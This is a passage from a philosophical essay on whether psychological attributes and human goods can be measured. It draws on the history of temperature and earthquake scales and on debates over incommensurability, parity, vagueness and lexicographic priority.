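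If Michell restricted the claim to people who do lose their abilities in the same order, the order would be complete only because of who was in the group, and one new patient with an unusual illness could make it incomplete. *Thorndike's Credo* (Michell, 2020), which traces psychometrics to the conviction that every science must measure, describes the attributes behind test performance as partial orders. That seems the better description. It doesn't weaken the negative half of his argument, since a partial order is even further from a quantity than a complete one, but it removes his best-developed example of an attribute that is ordinal by nature.

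The most important objection is that a theorist need not identify an attribute with a list of abilities. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described what a test is meant to assess as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". On this view, climbing stairs and getting into a bathtub are signs of functional independence and do not constitute it, so they can differ in kind even if levels of independence do not.

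Suppose we had no thermometers and ranked ovens by what melts in them. Only butter melts in the coolest, butter and beeswax in a warmer one, and butter, beeswax and tin in the hottest. Melting wax and melting tin are different changes, and the lists of melted things order the ovens by inclusion, just as the lists of activities order Grace, Henry and Iris. The three substances melt at roughly 35, 63 and 232 °C, so the step from beeswax to tin is about six times as large as the step from butter to beeswax. But someone who knew only what melted, and reasoned as Michell does, might wrongly conclude that being hot is merely ordinal.

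Michell asks in his article on Binet how a homogeneous attribute could produce such varied effects. In the example, temperature does so because the substances differ. Likewise, some general physical reserve might be quantitative, and as it declined, a person might lose one activity after another because each requires a different level of it.

### What the theorist still owes

The reply blocks Michell's argument but gives no reason to think that the attribute is quantitative. We believe that the ovens differ by amounts because physicists know much about temperature that does not come from lists of melted things. Michell complains that after sixty years psychometricians had not defined any of their postulated attributes except by the behaviour it supposedly causes. "Mathematical ability", for example, is defined as whatever causes success at mathematics. If that is all anyone can say about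 it, it is hard to know what an amount of it would be.

Larroulet Philippi accepts much of this complaint. He thinks that postulating a quantity makes sense only as a long-term working hypothesis, which researchers have to develop and test. Someone who postulates a physical reserve would have to say what it is, how much of it each activity requires, and what else affects whether a person can do that activity. She would then have to derive predictions that could turn out false, such as that estimates of Henry's reserve from two different sets of activities will agree. She would also have to explain why some people lose their abilities in an unusual order. Arthritis in the hands might explain why one patient struggles to dress but can still climb stairs, but if most patients needed their own explanation, a single reserve would explain little.

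Few researchers in the human sciences do this. Larroulet Philippi cites methodologists who find that their colleagues mostly avoid theory and apply ready-made statistical models regardless of the subject. To the extent that this is true, he says, their optimism about measurement is unmotivated. Researchers who use classical test theory may be unable to make this reply, because they have no theory of an attribute that causes the scores.

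Michell goes too far in concluding that, by default, we should take psychological attributes to be heterogeneous orders. If nobody has a good theory of what mathematical ability is, we do not know whether it has amounts. And if we go only by what pupils can do, the default is a partial order. Michell sometimes makes the more cautious claim that the argument gives a *prima facie* reason to think that these attributes are ordinal. The optimists' reply is much weaker against that claim until they produce some theories.

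### Is anything completely ordered but not quantitative?

Larroulet Philippi raises the possibility that there are no scientifically interesting ordinal attributes, and that every attribute is either a quantity, which we may not yet know how to measure, or a mere classification. He notes that the usual reasons for denying that something is a quantity, such as that it has several dimensions, also imply that it is not ordinal. These two categories leave out partial orders, but he is right that complete orders without amounts are hard to find.

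Kant's concepts are the clearest case in logic, and they refute the claim that order always entails quantity. But they form a complete order only because we chose a single branch. "Oak" is neither more nor less specific than "human", because neither concept includes the other. Michell also mentions the security of prisons, the rigour of arguments and the romance of songs. These seem unlikely to come in amounts, but they may not form a complete order either. For example, a prison with high walls and few guards may be neither more nor less secure than one with low walls and many guards.

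An animal's stage of development is perhaps the best candidate for an attribute that is ordinal by nature. Every butterfly is first an egg, then a caterpillar, then a pupa and then an adult. Of any two butterflies, either one is at a later stage or they are at the same stage, and this order does not depend on any regulation. Hatching and turning into a pupa are different changes, and neither is obviously the larger. The number of days between them is a quantity, but it varies from one insect to another, and developing more slowly does not make a caterpillar's stage a different one. A biologist might reply that the stages are only the visible signs of some continuous process of growth, but she would then need to provide a theory of that process.

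The strongest precedent on the other side is temperature, which people once knew only as hotter and colder but which turned out to be quantitative. Loudness may be another, if the experiments with headphones hold up. These examples show that we should not infer that an attribute lacks amounts just because we experience only an order, but they leave open whether pleasure or friendship is quantitative too.

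For human goods, the view that an attribute is merely ordinal may be the hardest of the three to defend. Suppose one friendship can be closer than another, but not by any amount, because trust, affection and shared history are too different to add. It is then hard to see why they should always combine to make one of two friendships closer, or the two equally close. When one pair of friends has more trust and another has more shared history, whatever prevents us from comparing differences in closeness may also prevent us from ranking the friendships.

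## Establishing quantity through theory and experiment

Physicists began with the working hypothesis that temperature is quantitative. They built instruments on that assumption, used the readings to find laws, and used the laws to improve the instruments. No single experiment established the hypothesis. Eran Tal, quoted by Larroulet Philippi, writes that such a hypothesis gains or loses support through "its ability to make data cohere with theories and background knowledge".

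This *coherentist* account of measurement differs from the representational theory mainly over evidence. Its supporters can agree that a quantity needs additive structure, but they doubt that researchers usually discover this structure by testing axioms on raw data. According to *Measurement in Science*, the values researchers assign should fit what is already known about the attribute, which suggests that the researchers are measuring the right thing. The values should also agree across instruments and environments, which suggests that they are not just a product of one instrument.

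Agreement between theory and data is weak evidence, though, if researchers can adjust both until they match. Physical scientists do make such adjustments. When John Dalton proposed that elements combine in whole-number proportions, some of the best measurements disagreed with him, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming that he was right. This was reasonable only because the improved techniques could still have given proportions that contradicted him. The evidence about temperature is convincing for the same reason, since it could have turned out differently at every stage.

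### Instruments that only ranked

The earliest instruments for comparing temperatures, from around 1600, were *thermoscopes*. A typical one had a glass bulb of air above a column of water, and the air expanded as it warmed and pushed the water down. People could see which of two rooms was hotter, but not by how much. Even this ranking was unreliable. The University of Virginia physics notes *Heat I* explain that thermoscopes also responded to atmospheric pressure, as Blaise Pascal pointed out in the 1640s, so a change in the weather could make a room seem warmer. Sealed glass tubes of liquid fixed this, but there was little uniformity between instruments until Daniel Fahrenheit's work almost a hundred years later.

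Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), a summary of Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, explains that scientists also had to decide what could count as a fixed point. Early proposals included the melting of butter and the heat of human blood. Scientists could choose between such proposals without a numerical scale. If a thermoscope reaches the same mark every time it is placed in melting ice, but different marks under different people's arms, melting ice is the better fixed point.

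At this stage, the evidence could have counted against the idea that bodies can even be ordered by temperature. If thermoscopes containing different fluids had kept ranking the same bodies in opposite ways, and nobody had found a disturbance like air pressure to explain it, scientists would have had little reason to think the instruments were all responding to one attribute.

### Does the fluid expand evenly?

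A thermometer maker could mark the liquid's level at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the distance into 100 equal parts. But equal parts of the tube correspond to equal steps of temperature only if the liquid expands evenly. Chang reproduces figures from the 1830s for three liquids in the same five baths.

| Liquid | Freezing | Cool bath | Middle bath | Hot bath | Boiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
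| Mercury | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Alcohol | 0 | 22 | 44 | 70 | 100 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 26 | 57 | 100 |

All three liquids give the same order for the baths. But the step from freezing to the middle bath equals the step from there to boiling when measured with mercury, while the second step is almost three times the first when measured with water.

To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which we cannot know without a thermometer we trust. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*. We want to infer an unobserved attribute from something we can observe, using a law that connects them, but we seem unable to test the law without already knowing the values of both.

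Some philosophers proposed to escape the circle by stipulating that mercury expands evenly, which would fix what "equal steps of temperature" means. But stipulation would make the choice of standard arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists chose their standards based on evidence and later replaced them with better ones.

### Heat and temperature

Part of that evidence came from Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist who distinguished heat from temperature around 1760. Fenby's *Heat* (1987) quotes a historian's judgement that the modern science of heat began with this distinction. Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer. Boiling water does the same. According to Scientific American's *The Measurement of Heat with the Thermometer*, a pound of steam contains enough heat to bring roughly five and a half pounds of cold water to the boil, although a thermometer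 reads the same in the steam as in boiling water.

Black also found that different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree. Suppose we mix a litre of water at 20 °C with a litre of mercury at 52 °C, and the mixture settles at 30 °C. The mercury has cooled by 22 degrees and the water has warmed by 10. If the water gained all the heat that the mercury lost, a litre of water needs 2.2 times as much heat per degree as a litre of mercury.

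We can use this ratio to predict other mixtures. If the water starts at 50 °C and the mercury at 82 °C, they are again 32 degrees apart, so the mixture should settle at 60 °C. This prediction depends on the sizes of the steps, and it is roughly correct if we use a mercury thermometer. With a water thermometer, the ratio would be about 3.5 in the first mixture and 2.7 in the second, so we could not use one to predict the other.

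Sherry's *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) argues that Black's work made it possible to distinguish thermometers, which register the sizes of differences, from thermoscopes. *Thermometer*, an entry in an old scientific dictionary, reports that the German philosopher Christian Wolff held that so-called thermometers were only thermoscopes. He had a good case until Black's work, because the numbers on the tube did little except rank things by how hot they were. Differences between the numbers then appeared in laws that made correct predictions.

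These experiments could have produced evidence against the hypothesis. If the ratio for water and mercury had varied erratically with the starting temperatures, whatever liquid was in the thermometer, nobody could have calculated anything from differences in temperature. But even a steady ratio does not prove that mercury expands evenly, unless water and mercury each need the same amount of heat for each degree at every temperature. Dalton doubted that this was true of water, and it is not exactly true.

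### What justified equal intervals

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tried to compare thermometers without assuming anything about heat. He required only that two thermometers of the same type agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures, because those made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees. Air thermometers passed, even when filled with air of different densities. If every type had failed as mercury did, physicists would have had no stable readings to base a scale on.

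Regnault's test was a good way to find a reliable instrument, but it could not show that the instrument's steps were equal. If all air thermometers agree, then the squares of their readings also agree, and squaring changes which steps are equal.

In the 1850s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used thermodynamics to define the ratio of two temperatures. He considered an ideal engine that takes in heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and releases the rest to a colder body. The ratio of the heat taken in to the heat released depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on what the engine is made of. Kelvin defined the ratio of the temperatures as equal to this ratio of heats.

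Suppose one ideal engine takes in 373 joules of heat at 100 °C and releases 323 joules at 50 °C, and a second takes in those 323 joules and releases 273 joules at 0 °C. Each engine does 50 joules of work, so the two temperature differences are equal on Kelvin's scale. A single engine working between 100 °C and 0 °C would do 100 joules of work, so the whole difference is the sum of the two smaller ones. Adding temperature differences therefore has a physical meaning.

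Nobody can build an ideal engine, but Kelvin and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from the behaviour the theory predicts for an ideal gas. Between the freezing and boiling points of water, the corrections to a gas thermometer were a small fraction of a degree. If the corrections had depended on the gas even after they allowed for its known properties, that would have been evidence against the theory.

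Theory still left open which temperature scale to use. Kelvin's first scale, proposed in 1848, was in effect the logarithm of his later one, and both used the same facts about engines. Physicists prefer the later scale because the laws of gases and energy are simpler on it. The choice is like the one between momentum and its logarithm.

Temperature therefore supports the coherentist account. Black's mixtures, Regnault's comparisons and Kelvin's engines each relied on assumptions that were open to question, but these assumptions were mostly different. *Measurement in Science* makes the same point about using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. We can address the apparent circularity by checking the mercury thermometer against one that keeps a gas at constant volume and records its pressure, whose readings can be used without assuming that anything expands.

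### The size of an earthquake

Psychologists might object that physicists could heat, cool and mix things as they liked. Larroulet Philippi and Miguel Ohnesorge think earthquakes are a closer parallel to human attributes. Seismologists cannot produce earthquakes at will, the causes are complicated and mostly inaccessible, and people wanted to measure earthquakes for practical reasons.

Early scales graded earthquakes by their effects. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, describes the Rossi–Forel scale, which sorted earthquakes into ten levels of intensity by signs such as seismograph readings, general panic and damage to buildings. Nothing suggested that the step from level III to level V was as large as the step from V to VII. The signs did not always increase together, so the same earthquake could fit different levels at the same place.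 These scales resemble questionnaires that add up different symptoms of depression.

In 1935 the American seismologist Charles Richter proposed measuring earthquakes through a single effect, the largest movement that a standard seismometer recorded. He distinguished an earthquake's size from this movement, which also depends on distance, depth and the ground under the instrument. Larroulet Philippi calls Richter's method a *causal-residual approach*, in which size is whatever still makes the movement vary after we remove the influence of the other known causes. Richter corrected for distance and used only earthquakes in southern California, where he assumed the other causes were roughly constant.

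If *A* is the recorded movement and *A*₀(*d*) is the movement that a standard small earthquake would produce at the same distance *d*, the magnitude is

*M* = log₁₀[*A* / *A*₀(*d*)].

Richter set *A*₀ at 0.001 mm for a distance of 100 km. An earthquake that produces a movement of 10 mm at that distance has magnitude 4, because 10 is 10,000 (10⁴) times 0.001. At 200 km the standard movement is about a third as large, so the same earthquake should produce a movement of about 3.2 mm.

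This characterization could be tested in two ways. Stations at different distances should assign the same magnitude to the same earthquake, and the ratio between the needle movements from two earthquakes should be the same at every distance. If one earthquake moved the needle ten times as far as another at 100 km but only three times as far at 200 km, no correction for distance alone could give each earthquake the same magnitude at both distances. According to the University of Washington's *Richter scale*, Richter found that the decline in shaking with distance fitted a single curve.

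Richter's scale passed these tests, but it was less reliable for earthquakes above about magnitude 7. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *How Are Earthquakes Measured?*, a scale based on *seismic moment* replaced it in 1979 for this reason. Seismic moment is the area of the fault that slips, multiplied by the distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. If twice the area slips the same distance in the same rock, the moment doubles, so ratios of moments have a clear physical meaning. According to an article in Scientific American, one unit of magnitude corresponds to about a thirtyfold increase in moment, but small fault movements sometimes cause unexpectedly large magnitudes. Richter's steps were therefore only an approximate guide to the quantity that seismologists eventually settled on.

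### Trendler's argument from disturbance

In 2009 Günter Trendler argued that psychologists cannot follow this path. He called his argument the *Millean Quantity Objection*, after John Stuart Mill, and it does not depend on Michell's claim that psychological attributes are merely ordinal. It can be put as follows:

1. We can measure an attribute that we do not observe directly only by discovering how it is related to its effects.
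2. Those effects usually have many causes. To discover the relation, researchers must be able to reproduce the same degree of the attribute, vary it separately and shield it from disturbances.
3. Psychologists cannot manipulate psychological attributes or shield them from disturbances to the necessary extent.
4. So psychological attributes cannot be measured.

Trendler's model of success is Georg Ohm, who discovered in the 1820s how an electric current depends on the wire it flows through. The batteries of the time gave unsteady currents, so Ohm replaced them with two joined metals, keeping one junction in boiling water and the other in ice. With a steady source, he could change the wire and attribute any change in the force on a magnetic needle to the wire. Trendler doubts that psychologists could ever hold someone's anxiety steady while they change something else.

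Markus and Borsboom, in *The cat came back* (2012), thought this general strategy might be fruitful but found several faults in the argument. One is confusing what must be true for a measurement to work with what researchers must know. A mercury thermometer works only if the glass expands in the same way each time. Early makers did not need to know this before they started, and physicists learned where the glass expanded differently by comparing readings. Similarly, a test may require that two people with the same ability have the same chance of success on a question, but researchers need not identify two such people in advance.

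Markus and Borsboom also object that the argument would rule out qualitative psychology. If disturbances prevent us from ever knowing that two people are equally anxious, they might also prevent us from knowing that one is more anxious than the other. This objection seems weaker, because large differences can be obvious despite disturbances that would ruin a comparison of small ones. For example, we can tell that someone having a panic attack is more anxious than someone dozing in a chair.

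A reader who commented on *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* similarly objected that Ohm's needle never pointed in exactly the same direction twice either, so if measurement required perfect sameness, nobody could measure anything. The reader added that experimental psychologists have methods for checking whether a change in conditions affects one mental process without affecting others. Trendler could reply that he requires only enough control to find a law, and that the needle was steady enough for that.

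Earthquakes are a more serious problem for Trendler's second premise. Richter could not reproduce an earthquake, vary its size or shield it from anything, so he chose his data carefully and corrected for distance. But seismologists already had a quantitative effect to work with, since the movement of a needle is a length, and they knew a good deal about how waves travel through rock. The premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version still holds. Researchers who cannot remove a disturbance have to know enough about it to correct for it, and psychologists seldom know enough.

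Andrew Kyngdon replied in 2013 that measurement might already have been achieved. He had worked on the Lexile programme, which measures reading ability. Its designers used a version of the Rasch model, but they also proposed a formula for a text's difficulty, based on its average sentence length and the rarity of its words. They can therefore calculate how difficult a passage should be before anyone reads it.

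Larroulet Philippi points out that this makes tests like Richter's possible. Passages of different difficulty should assign the same ability to the same pupil, and the ratio between two pupils' odds of success should be the same at every level of difficulty. The formula allows another check. A passage with long sentences and common words can have the same calculated difficulty as one with short sentences and rare words. If some pupils consistently do better on the first and others on the second, a single amount of reading ability cannot explain their results.

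In his rejoinder, *Measurement in psychology*, Trendler asked when researchers are entitled to say they have achieved measurement. He set out criteria, showed how physicists had met them for quantities such as temperature, and concluded that Kyngdon's evidence was insufficient. Larroulet Philippi does not claim that the Lexile programme has succeeded either. Trendler's question is a fair one for the optimists, but psychologists' failure to meet his criteria so far does not show that they never could.

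### Measures that fit people's values

Successful quantification can also change what researchers measure. Many philosophers now think that scientists should follow the values of the people affected when a choice in designing a measure has moral consequences and the evidence does not settle it. Ohnesorge calls this the *alignment approach*. For example, the staff and users of a British charity helped choose a definition of wellbeing and the questions for measuring it. Ohnesorge objects that the approach's supporters assume, without evidence, that researchers can reach a quantitative measure by many routes, one for each group's values.

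Ohnesorge uses seismology to question whether quantitative measures serve the people they are meant for. Residents cared about shaking and damage where they lived, and seismologists used their reports to draw intensity maps that showed where it was dangerous to build. Magnitude and moment give each earthquake a single number, which is of little use for such maps. Ohnesorge concludes that seismologists could quantify earthquake size only by redefining it as something that mattered more to theorists than to residents. If this is common, scientists will often have to choose between a measure that is quantitative and one that serves the people it was meant for. He does not recommend giving up quantification, but he thinks its political legitimacy must come from somewhere else.

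One case cannot show how often this happens, and the case itself is less clear than Ohnesorge suggests. Engineers also measure ground acceleration at particular places, a quantity that matters to the people who live there. Ohnesorge's paper mentions that carbon emissions can be assigned either to the country that makes a product or to the country that consumes it. Both totals are in tonnes, so a choice between values can be a choice between two quantities. He could reply that chemists had already quantified mass before anyone had to choose how to assign emissions. That seems right, and it is why his warning applies to wellbeing, for which nobody has yet found a measure with a well-supported quantitative structure.

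### What research on a human attribute would have to show

Ohnesorge observes that in clear cases of quantification, the distances between degrees stay stable under controlled conditions and agree closely across instruments, and that the scale often leads to new discoveries. To apply this to pain, researchers might start from the hypothesis that heat and pressure on the skin both cause amounts of pain. They would need at least two procedures with different weaknesses. For example, they could ask people to match each pain to the brightness of a light, which may depend on attention, and ask how much money they would accept to feel it again, which depends on how rich they are.

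Suppose that, according to the matches, three levels of heat are equally spaced. The payments should then give the same spacing once the researchers correct for wealth. They would have to work out that correction from other evidence, not choose one that makes the two procedures agree. If the spacings still differed after the researchers had looked for other disturbances, this would count against the hypothesis. Agreement would support it, but both procedures might share a distortion, as two water thermometers do.

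The next step would be to find a law that involves differences in pain, as the law for Black's mixtures involves differences in temperature. Perhaps a given dose of a painkiller removes the same amount of pain whether heat or pressure caused it. Researchers could estimate this amount from experiments with heat and use it to predict how much more pressure people would tolerate after taking the drug. A theory of how the drug works would also have to explain why it would remove a fixed amount of pain rather than a fixed proportion.

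Sherry argues that temperature is a better model for thinking about mental attributes than the models of measurement theory. About two and a half centuries separated the first thermoscopes from Kelvin's scale, so slow progress in psychology does not prove that mental attributes lack amounts. But temperature is also a demanding model, because Black could predict the temperature of a mixture before Kelvin's scale existed, and theories of most human attributes do not yet yield predictions of this kind. Larroulet Philippi adds that researchers need not try to quantify everything, since much valuable research describes people's experiences without measuring them.

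## What "unmeasurable in principle" can mean for a human good

People who say that health, autonomy or friendship cannot be measured often mean that these goods lack the structure a measure would represent, not just that nobody has found a way to measure them. The structure could be missing in several ways, and each would rule out something different.

### Five meanings

| What the claim could mean | What it rules out | How to test it | What numbers can still represent |
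|---|---|---|---|
| *Several attributes*: the word covers more than one respect in which things differ | One measure under that name | Ask people who disagree about a ranking to say exactly what they are ranking, and see whether they still disagree | Each attribute separately |
| *Partial order*: some pairs are unranked but not equal | A complete ranking | Slightly improve one of two things that seem level, and see whether it pulls ahead | A list of numbers for each thing |
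| *Merely ordinal*: the order is complete, but there is no additive structure | Any answer to "how much more?" | Check the cancellation conditions, and look for other explanations if they fail | Places in the ranking |
| *Absolute priority*: any gain in one component outranks every gain in another | A single number that adds up the components, and sometimes any single number | Look for a gain in the lesser component that makes up for a tiny loss in the greater | A pair of numbers, compared one after the other |
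| *Out of reach*: the attribute is quantitative, but no procedure can reach it | Knowledge of the amounts | Look for a theory that gives independent evidence of amounts | Differences and ratios, though nobody knows them |

A good that is only out of reach is still measurable in principle. A particular dinosaur weighed some definite number of kilograms on the day it hatched, though no procedure will ever reveal that number exactly. One estimate can therefore be closer than another, and it makes sense to give each estimate a probability. If a good has one of the other four defects, some questions about it have no answer, so no estimate can be close to correct.

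We believe the dinosaur had a weight because people have weighed many other animals. We have no similar evidence that friendship comes in amounts. Anyone who thinks it comes in amounts nobody can discover needs a theory to support this, as the theory of heat supported the view that temperature is a quantity.

The simplest case is a word that covers several attributes. Two people may disagree about which of two cities is bigger because one means population and the other means area. Both attributes are quantities, and the disagreement ends once they say which one they mean. Likewise, a good might have no measure under its usual name even though researchers could measure every attribute the name covers.

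A single attribute can have several components. Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that one thing is never simply better than another, only better in some respect, but she allows that the respect may be just a list. For example, "goodness as a career" might stand for pay, interesting work, pleasant colleagues and time for family life. If two people agree on this list and on all the facts about two careers but still cannot say which career is better, clearer wording will not help them, because their difficulty is with how the careers are ordered.

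### No common unit and no ranking

Philosophers usually call these difficulties "incommensurability", a term they use in several ways. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends distinguishing two ideas. Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both. Two things are *incomparable* in some respect if nothing positive can be said about how they compare in that respect, such as that one is better or that they are equally good.

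Diamond is harder than talc even if hardness has no unit, so the lack of a unit doesn't imply that things can't be ranked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" differently, to describe two things when neither is better and they are not equally good. The entry notes that philosophers have no special term for an order without amounts, where one thing is better than another but not by any amount. They have also paid this kind of order less attention, which may be why debates about whether goods can be measured so often turn into debates about whether they can be ranked.

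### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that some things are neither ranked nor equal goes back at least to the 1950s. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Chang's version compares a career as a lawyer with a career as a philosopher:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the original legal career.
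3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the original legal career and the philosophical one are not equally good.

If the two careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The extra $1,000 would then put the legal career ahead, which contradicts the third premise. The same reasoning showed that Ann and Bert were not equally independent, because the two remained unranked after Ann regained an ability. In their case the premises followed from a definition, but here they depend on people's judgements about careers.

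The second premise is hard to dispute, but the other two may rest on confusing "we cannot tell that it is better" with "it is not better". Suppose a shopper holds a bag of rice and a large cushion and cannot tell which is heavier. Adding ten grains of rice makes the bag heavier, but he still cannot tell whether it is heavier than the cushion. If he concluded both times that neither was heavier, the small-improvement argument would lead him to think that weight is only partially ordered.

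Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain every case. Someone who tastes a sharp coffee and a fragrant tea may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. There is no further fact about what tastes better to her that she could have missed. Chang also describes a committee that studies two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither is more talented. She says the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who thinks such judgements are always mistaken has to explain why people keep making them.

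The coffee example is convincing for tastes, on which people have special authority, but less helpful for health or friendship, about which they can be wrong. The shopper example also suggests an explanation for the committee's judgement. People compare similar things more precisely than very different ones, so they may miss a small difference between a bag of rice and a cushion that would be obvious between two bags of rice. The same pattern of judgements can therefore occur when the attribute is a quantity, though the committee may still be right.

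### Parity

If the argument is sound, one thing can be neither better nor worse than another, nor equally good. Most philosophers would conclude that the two are incomparable. Chang thinks they may instead be *on a par*, which she regards as a fourth way two things can compare.

To show this, Chang compares Mozart with Michelangelo and supposes that neither is more creative and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a long series of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that such a small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. We can therefore work back up the series and conclude that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

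Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Similar reasoning would show that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. The objection seems right, because many steps that each seem to make no difference can add up to a large one, and the argument gives no reason to think that comparability is an exception.

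Giving each of two careers a single number misrepresents them whether they are on a par or incomparable, because one number must be greater than the other or the two must be equal. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that giving each career a range of numbers does not work either. On that approach, one career counts as better only if its whole range lies above the other's, and overlapping ranges mean the careers are on a par.

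One difficulty with ranges appears when we compare the two careers. Call the legal career *L* and the philosophical career *P*, and let *L*+ and *P*+ be the same careers with $1,000 more. Suppose the extra money does not make either career better than the other, so *L*+ is not better than *P* and *P*+ is not better than *L*. Since *L*+ is better than *L*, its range starts above the top of *L*'s. Since *L*+ is not better than *P*, the top of *P*'s range must be at least as high as the bottom of *L*+'s. *P*'s range therefore reaches higher than *L*'s. The range for *P*+ lies entirely above *P*'s, so it also lies entirely above *L*'s. That would make *P*+ better than *L*, which contradicts the assumption.

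A list of numbers can avoid this problem. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz notes that we may still be able to represent incommensurable items by vectors, which are lists of numbers in a fixed order. We could score each career on pay, interest and free time, and count one as better than another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. A raise then improves the legal career without putting it ahead of a philosophical career that leaves more free time.

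### Broome's reply that the comparison is vague

Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, explains hard comparisons without gaps in the order. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange, and the purples are definitely not. For some colours in between, it is unclear whether they are redder, because "redder than" is vague. On his view, "better than" is vague in the same way. When two careers are hard to compare, it is neither false nor definitely true that one is better than the other.

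Broome used to rely on what he called the *collapsing principle*. It implies that if it is definitely false that staying at home is better than leaving, but not definitely false that leaving is better than staying, then leaving is definitely better. The principle would rule out pairs that are definitely unranked. If there were such pairs, the boundary between them and the pairs in which leaving is better would be vague. At that boundary, staying would definitely not be better but it would be unclear whether leaving was, which the principle does not allow.

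Broome now accepts that the collapsing principle has exceptions. In one of them, Luke Elson prefers large countries to all others for his holidays, and size is all he cares about. Ireland is not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome considers this example sound but contrived. Elson himself thinks that hard comparisons are vague, and he defends that view without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

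Broome's main argument now uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between staying in occupied France with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose that on Monday he could leave by a fairly safe route but decides to stay. On Tuesday only a dangerous route is left, and he takes it. This is worse than leaving on Monday, although neither decision looks like a mistake on its own.

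If "better" is vague between several complete rankings, Broome can explain what went wrong. On each ranking, either leaving by the safe route was better than staying, or staying was at least as good as the safe route and therefore better than the dangerous one. So on every ranking the student made a wrong choice, though it may be unclear which choice it was. If staying and leaving were instead unranked on both days, he never chose a worse option.

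This is an advantage of Broome's view, but not a decisive one. A believer in incomparability could say that each of the student's choices was permissible and that the mistake was to combine them, like buying a concert ticket and then booking a holiday for the same week.

The small-improvement argument cannot settle the dispute, as Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument*, because people would make the same judgements about the careers if the comparison were vague. The example of Ann and Bert shows that a partial order need not involve vagueness, since it is definitely false that either can do everything the other can. But this depends on defining independence by lists of abilities, and "better career" and "closer friendship" are less clearly defined.

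The two views have different consequences for measurement, although Broome does not discuss them. If "better" is vague between complete rankings, a researcher can choose one, state her choice and assign numbers to it. She would then be measuring one of the things "better" could mean, like a geographer who decides to use "bigger" to mean "more populous". If some pairs are truly unranked, any complete ranking she chooses adds comparisons that do not exist, as the assessor did by counting Ann's and Bert's activities.

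### Absolute priority

A good can also resist measurement even when any two cases of it can be ranked. Suppose that autonomy has two components, freedom from other people's control and the range of options a person has. Both are quantities, but any gain in freedom, however small, outranks any gain in options. To compare two people's autonomy, we first compare their freedom, and we consider their options only if they are equally free. Mathematicians call this a *lexicographic* order, because dictionaries order words by the first letter, then by the second, and so on.

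The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no assignment of single real numbers can represent such an order when both components vary continuously. The proof assumes that one exists and derives a contradiction. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the number assigned to somebody with freedom *x* and options *y*.

1. Take any level of freedom *x*, and compare two people at that level whose options are 0 and 1. The second is more autonomous, so *u*(*x*, 1) is greater than *u*(*x*, 0), and there is an interval between the two numbers.
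2. Take a higher level of freedom, *x*′. Even with no options, somebody at this level is more autonomous than anyone at level *x*, so *u*(*x*′, 0) is greater than *u*(*x*, 1). The intervals for different levels of freedom therefore never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. If we choose one fraction from each interval, every level of freedom has a fraction of its own.
4. This is impossible. All the fractions can be put in a single sequence, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the points of a continuous range cannot, so there are more levels of freedom than fractions.

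Pairs of numbers represent the order perfectly if we compare the first numbers and use the second only to break ties. Both components could even have units and be measured with precise instruments.

The proof requires freedom to vary continuously. If freedom only came in steps, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, we could give each person the score *x* + *y*/(1 + *y*), where *x* is their freedom and *y* is their range of options. The fraction is always less than 1, so no range of options could make up for a single step of freedom, and one number would represent the whole order. But equal gains in options would not raise the score equally. Going from 0 to 1 adds a half, while going from 1 to 2 adds only a sixth. No other score could avoid this, because if equal gains in options always raised the score equally, enough of them would eventually outweigh a step of freedom. Absolute priority rules that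 out, and so violates the Archimedean property, which requires that enough small gains eventually exceed any larger one.

Some people seem to give one kind of health care absolute priority over another. Kelleher's *Efficiency and Equity in Health* describes a study by Peter Ubel and colleagues that began with how people valued various states of health. These values implied that curing 10 cases of appendicitis was worth as much as curing between 111 and 1,000 cases of mild hand pain. When the researchers asked the same people directly how many cases of hand pain would be equivalent, 17 of 42 said an infinite number.

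Their answers do not prove that the priority is absolute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one thing can be better than any amount of another even if a single scale measures both. For example, the first case of hand pain might count for 1, the next for a half, the next for a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches 2, so if a case of appendicitis counts for 5, no number of hand pains will match it. Researchers could test whether the priority is absolute by asking how many cases of hand pain people would leave untreated to reduce one patient's risk of appendicitis by one in a billion, since anyone who names a limit is willing to trade one for the other.

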